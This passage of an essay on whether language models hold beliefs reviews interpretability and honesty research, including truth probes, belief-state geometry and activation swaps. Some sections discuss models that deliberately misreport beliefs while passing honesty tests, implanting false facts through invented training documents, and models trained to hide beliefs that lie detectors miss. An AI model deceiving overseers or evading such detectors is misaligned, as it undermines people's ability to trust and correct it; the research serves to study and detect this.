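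MASK compares what one instance of a model says under pressure with what other instances say without it. This is fair enough for the poverty rate, because every instance would have to get it from the same weights, and Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim to offer new evidence. The comparison would be less fair for something an instance could only have learned from its own conversation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that in one of MASK's six types of example, the prompt supplies the facts and MASK includes no neutral questions. For that type, MASK assumes that the model believes what the prompt says, which isn't guaranteed.

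The method also depends on the model answering neutral questions sincerely. If a model had learned to deny that the bridge is closed no matter who asks or how, and planned every route as though it were open, MASK would record a belief that the bridge was open and score the model as honest but mistaken. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough system could similarly pass their own tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

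## What has been found inside language models

A false denial that MASK would miss might still show in a language model's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that examining a language model's internals suits it better than the methods we use on people. Bets can reveal a person's degrees of belief, but a language model can't receive the winnings and may have no desire for them. Researchers who have a model's weights can read every activation, change a few, and rerun the same text from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

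Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder have since found coherence in strong models, which makes that doubt less pressing but doesn't show what inside the models produces the coherence.

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards for it:

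- Accuracy: the tags are mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the tags fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets the tag "true", its negation gets "false", rewording makes no difference, and the tags extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tags works across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers.
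- Use: the model relies on the tags in producing its output, in the way one would rely on a belief.

A representation can meet each standard to some degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat the representation as a belief.

They require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well and because interpreting any believer calls for something like Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the training text, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after processing most of the good text on the internet.

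Uniformity has less to do with what belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, though researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a new subject. They also accept that many theories of belief require no inner tag. Angus, for example, has a mental map but nothing in his head that marks the sentence about Edinburgh as true. A dispositionalist can therefore treat the standards as a test for one mechanism that might produce the right dispositions, rather than for belief itself.

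### Reading truth from activations

A probe classifies a sentence as true or false from some of the model's activations, without access to the sentence. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the activations for true sentences lie further along this direction than those for false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

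In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences they had labelled true or false, and the probes were very accurate. But the sentences included statements such as "Penguins can fly" and no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

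Collin Burns and colleagues had searched without labels for a probe whose numbers for a sentence and its negation added up to about 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. Probes that detect something other than truth can also meet this condition. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence might give "Penguins can fly" 0.1 and "Penguins cannot fly" 0.9, and a probe for what is true in some imaginary world might also give numbers that add up to 1.

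Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and nearly all the true ones are also easy to check online and widely accepted. Labels are therefore of limited help in showing which of these properties a probe detects. The properties do not always occur together on questions such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, but those questions have no agreed labels for training or testing a probe.

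*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the finding about negation and proposes that whether a probe generalises depends more on the language model than on the probe. Its test used probes trained on affirmative statements about six topics and applied them to the corresponding negative statements. Any result better than chance counted as success, which is a low bar for a method that is supposed to read beliefs.

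A network processes text in successive layers, and some of the disagreement may also come from researchers examining different ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions vary a good deal between layers, emerging in earlier layers for factual statements and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein could accept this, since a network may have to evaluate A and B separately before it can evaluate "A and B". The method would still be uniform if we knew in advance which layer to read for each sentence.

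Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing a model to judge whether statements are correct changes the truth directions considerably. This is harder to explain if each sentence has a lasting tag. Asking someone whether Paris is in France doesn't normally change whether they believe it, though it may change whether they are thinking about it.

### General and special directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested linear probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so chance is 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and also worked well on the other four kinds.

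The probes' success with fiction is a small problem for the idea that they detect beliefs about the world. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in this test, but readers of Tolkien don't believe it happened. One could reply that the model treats the sentence as a claim about the story.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model answered a science question on its own, then switched to a different answer that a user with impressive qualifications preferred. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements were the ones that went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this second kind scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

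Some of the switched answers may not have been lies. If someone with a PhD in mathematics tells a student that the answer is A, the student may come to believe it. Ying and colleagues take the model's answer without the user's message to be its real belief, but an instance that has read the message is in a different state. Probes trained on the switched answers did detect them, so the activations differ in some way, but the difference needn't be between believing and not believing.

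A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from one that works everywhere to others that work for a single subject. A general direction could exist even if the network had no general way of marking truth. For example, a network might have two activations, one that tracks truth for sentences about cities and another that tracks it for sentences about plants.

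| Sentence | Activations | Probe trained on cities | Probe that adds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about cities | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False, about cities | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| True, about plants | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, about plants | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The probe trained on cities gives every sentence about plants a score of 0, so it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. The probe that adds the activations classifies every sentence correctly. It meets the standard of uniformity because one method works for both subjects, but the network itself may never compute the sum or respond to it.

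Testing whether the network responds to a direction requires changing the activations. Ying and colleagues did this in a smaller Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one subject typically raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5 per cent, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The shifts mostly changed how much more probable the leading answer was, and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of the subject-specific ones, like the sum in the table, and that only the subject-specific ones affect what the model writes.

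Experiments like this need controls because a large enough change to a model's activations will disturb its output, whatever the direction represents. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the effect on the correct answer with the effect on random words and counts only the difference. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) also warns that two directions can be geometrically separate without having different causal roles.

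Even a clear effect on a model's answers to factual questions would show only one of the things that beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it began to recommend a newspaper, that would be better evidence that the model uses the representation. They admit that such tests are hard to design in general, because what a model does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. A model trying to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it will write different things from an honest one.

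These findings don't settle whether a network has a separate part for each belief, as particularism requires. The special directions separate broad subjects, such as definitions and ethics, but not individual beliefs such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws". Ramsey, Stich and Garon had doubted that a network could separate beliefs like these.

Even an improved probe would still respond only to activations, and two instances with the same weights and the same text have the same activations. So it would give the same reading for the two models that learned the word "arthritis" in different communities, even if they believe different things. At best, we can learn about a belief state from a probe, but we would also have to know about the model's situation to find out what it believes.

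### What an ideal predictor would have to keep track of

Researchers can usually check a truth probe only against their own labels. But if a very simple process generates the text, they can calculate exactly how an ideal observer's degrees of belief should change with each token, and look for those numbers in a network.

This work uses "belief state" in the engineering sense, to mean a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process. Suppose a machine that prints 0s and 1s is in one of two hidden states, A or B. In either state it is equally likely to print 0 or 1, but the digit printed in A is always followed by a 1, and the digit printed in B is always followed by a 0. One observer gives A a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.1. Both make the same prediction about the next digit, but they make different predictions about the one after it.

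| Probability of A | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 |

The observers would give the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the one after it. Seeing the next digit won't make them agree, because whichever digit appears is equally likely in A and in B. The distribution is therefore more than an observer's next prediction, but not more than all the predictions the observer would go on to make.

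A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token. If it lost a difference that doesn't affect that prediction, it would still predict badly one token later. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could in principle recover the difference by working everything out again from the earlier text, so experiments are needed to find out whether it keeps the distribution available.

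Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of such processes. An ideal observer who gives each hidden state i the probability η(i), and then sees the token x, should give each state j the new probability

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) P(x, j | i) ÷ Σᵢ η(i) P(x | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that a process in state i will print x and move to j, and P(x | i) is the chance that it will print x at all.

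One of the paper's examples is a process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), over and over. Someone who doesn't know where in the cycle it is starts by giving each position a probability of 1/3. If they then see 0 and 1, those digits must be the fixed pair, so a random digit comes next and then a 0. If they instead see 1 and 0, it is equally likely that the 0 was the random digit, so the fixed pair comes next, or that the 1 was, so the fixed 1 comes next, followed by a random digit. After either observation, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is never a 1 if they saw 0 and 1, and is a 1 three times out of four if they saw 1 and 0.

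For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each probability distribution over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The points that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal. The transformer had 64 activations at each position. Using regression, they found a two-dimensional projection of these activations that matched the ideal points, and the fractal was clearly visible in it.

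A regression can sometimes produce the pattern researchers are looking for even when it isn't there, so the researchers checked for this. When they shuffled which text went with which point, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data still worked on the rest. The pattern also emerged gradually as the network trained.

A second process prints two random digits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they match. After a first digit of 0, the next two must be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they must be 01 or 10, so the odds for the next digit are the same but the odds for the next two are not. This process has 36 distinct distributions, many of which give the same next prediction. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart they were in the network's activations. The ideal distributions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these distances, and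 the next predictions for only 31 per cent. The network had evidently kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. The pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all the layers. Shai and colleagues report that Keenan Pepper later found the same patterns in recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and can't look back at earlier tokens.

This is very good evidence of accuracy by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, but it provides little evidence of use. Shai and colleagues note that they didn't directly test whether the network updates its distribution by Bayes' theorem. They also didn't alter the distribution to see whether later predictions would change accordingly.

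A dispositionalist can also accept these results with little objection. An ideal predictor has to distinguish two texts if some possible future is more likely after one than after the other, and can otherwise treat them alike. This has the same form as Brown's definition, with possible futures in place of possible situations. So the state is separate from any one output, but the whole pattern of outputs it would lead to may still be what makes it that state. It also looks more like a holist's total belief state than a particularist's collection of separate beliefs, since one new digit can change the probability of every hidden state at once.

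These processes are much simpler than ordinary text. They have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, a full distribution over hidden states would need more numbers than the network has activations at any position, so a model could have at most a compressed version. Nobody can calculate the ideal distribution to compare it with.

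The hidden states behind human writing are whatever affects what people write next. If Ada wrongly thinks that the bridge is closed, she will write as though it were, and to predict her messages a model needs to keep track of what she thinks, which is a belief about Ada rather than about the bridge. Keeping track of the bridge as well may be the most efficient way to predict what thousands of people will write about it, but the experiments with digits can't show whether language models do this.

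### False facts put in on purpose

An ideal observer's probabilities are always correct given the evidence, and a truth probe learns from correct labels, so in both cases it is hard to distinguish what a model believes from what it ought to believe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Believe It or Not* by trying to make models believe false claims.

The researchers tried three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the facts were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down an offer in 2022, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first method was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second was a targeted edit to the weights, meant to change what the model associates with a subject. The third was further training on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles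 and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true and mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues then tested how deep the supposed belief went. For the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the right figure is 350°F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and had it estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. They also put pressure on the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

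The surgical edits did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of the fact and leaving the others unchanged. The prompts worked well on the practical tasks, but the model often stopped asserting the false fact once someone challenged it. The documents worked best. For all but the most implausible facts, the model applied the false fact in distant contexts, kept defending it when challenged, and sometimes argued that its opponent should accept it. Further reasoning made almost no difference in another model, Qwen3-32B. In one case, its reasoning covered both baking temperatures and included the point that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

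The model trained on the inverse cube law was less consistent. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles the case of Ellen and her rule about Spanish nouns. If Schwitzgebel is right about her, there may be no further fact about whether the model believes the law.

Standing firm under pressure is also a doubtful sign of belief. If Ada hears from a reliable source that the bridge has reopened, she should change her mind, and we wouldn't conclude that she never believed it was closed. The model that gave up what its prompt had told it may also have changed its mind for good reason, since everything it had learned in training counted against the prompt. The model that stood firm had been warned that it was trained on something false, and the warning was true. So these tests measure how entrenched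 a belief is, which matters for Slocum and colleagues' practical aims, but a shallow belief can still be a belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept whatever facts a special part of its prompt contains works better than prompting alone, but the resulting beliefs give way more easily in argument than those that come from documents.

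Slocum and colleagues also used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. These mostly classified the false facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false, which supports the idea that such probes detect what a model takes to be true, and not just what is true. But the probes gave the same result for the prompted model, which abandoned the false facts when challenged. This could mean that the probes failed, or that the prompted model did believe the false facts until someone persuaded it otherwise.

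In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained new probes specifically to tell the two apart. They tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts. Among the false facts implanted through documents, however, they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

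The probe's success in picking out false implanted facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected traces of this. The true implanted facts were meant to rule out such confusions, but they can't rule out all of them. The model might store a surprising fact differently from a dull one and still believe both, as a person might with a shocking headline and a dull one.

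Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined the opposite case, in which a model says one thing and believes another. Cooney trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their performance on other tasks. He then compared four lie detectors, two of which were probes. When models were prompted to lie, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and a detector based on word probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, with 82 per cent accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A model that consistently denied that the bridge was closed might therefore go undetected by both the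 probes and MASK.

Implanting a fact is close to the experiment that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could have run by training Network A on a seventeenth sentence. If a model stored each belief as a separate sentence, one might expect that researchers could insert "Cakes bake at 450°F" and the model would work out the consequences through its ordinary reasoning. The poor results of the surgical edits count a little against that idea, but they may only reflect the method, since Slocum and colleagues had to cut each detailed story into single sentences before inserting it. Training on documents isn't perfectly selective either. Without the ordinary web pages in the training data, the model tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

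### Words a model is ready to use

A more direct way to look for separable parts is to change one representation while a model is running. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did many such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in which a small change to the activations makes that word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand varied passages. The averaging is meant to identify what a model is ready to output if it becomes relevant, rather than what it is about to output in one particular place.

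Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activity the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of effects they calculated. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe, control and reason with. The comparison is about what the information does, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

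The words active inside a model can be quite different from the words it writes. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" was the most active word in several layers when the model was halfway through writing "crookedly". When they asked it to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later layers. In both cases, the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

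Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses a word's direction by replacing it with another word's. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, though its answer doesn't name it. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, and replacing it with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

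The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. In another experiment, replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers to China's. Swaps like this, across four categories of word and 16 kinds of question, gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The swaps worked well for countries and poorly for numbers.

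This is better evidence of use than the work on truth directions provides, and it is the sort of evidence that Clouseau's case seemed to need. We can test whether the model used "spider" to reach this answer by replacing it with "ant" and leaving the rest of the activations alone. The model then answers correctly for an ant, so its general knowledge is still intact.

A representation of spiders isn't yet a belief, however, because "spider" is neither true nor false. The model also has to treat it as the answer to which animal spins webs, and the swap doesn't show how it does that. Like all activations, these representations are temporary, so they are closer to a passing thought than to a standing belief. The lasting information that spiders have eight legs is in the weights, and the experiment doesn't show whether it is stored separately from other information there. The method also works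 only for concepts that have a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases.

One of their experiments does involve something more like a belief, about which language a passage is in. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model while it processed a question about the passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and gave the old currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence when the passage contained one.

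No single belief about the language fits all of these responses. The case is like that of Ben and the closed bridge. Marley-Payne would say that the model believes the passage is French relative to the task of answering questions about it, and Spanish relative to the task of continuing it. Dennett's distinction between opinions and the beliefs that guide action also fits fairly well, although here both kinds of response are text. A representationalist can add that the two kinds of response depend on different representations, and cite an experiment that changed one without changing the other.

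The word "Spanish" was about equally active during all four tasks before the swap. A probe trained to detect it would have succeeded in all of them, including the two where replacing it made no difference. The information that kept the continuation in Spanish must have been elsewhere in the activations.
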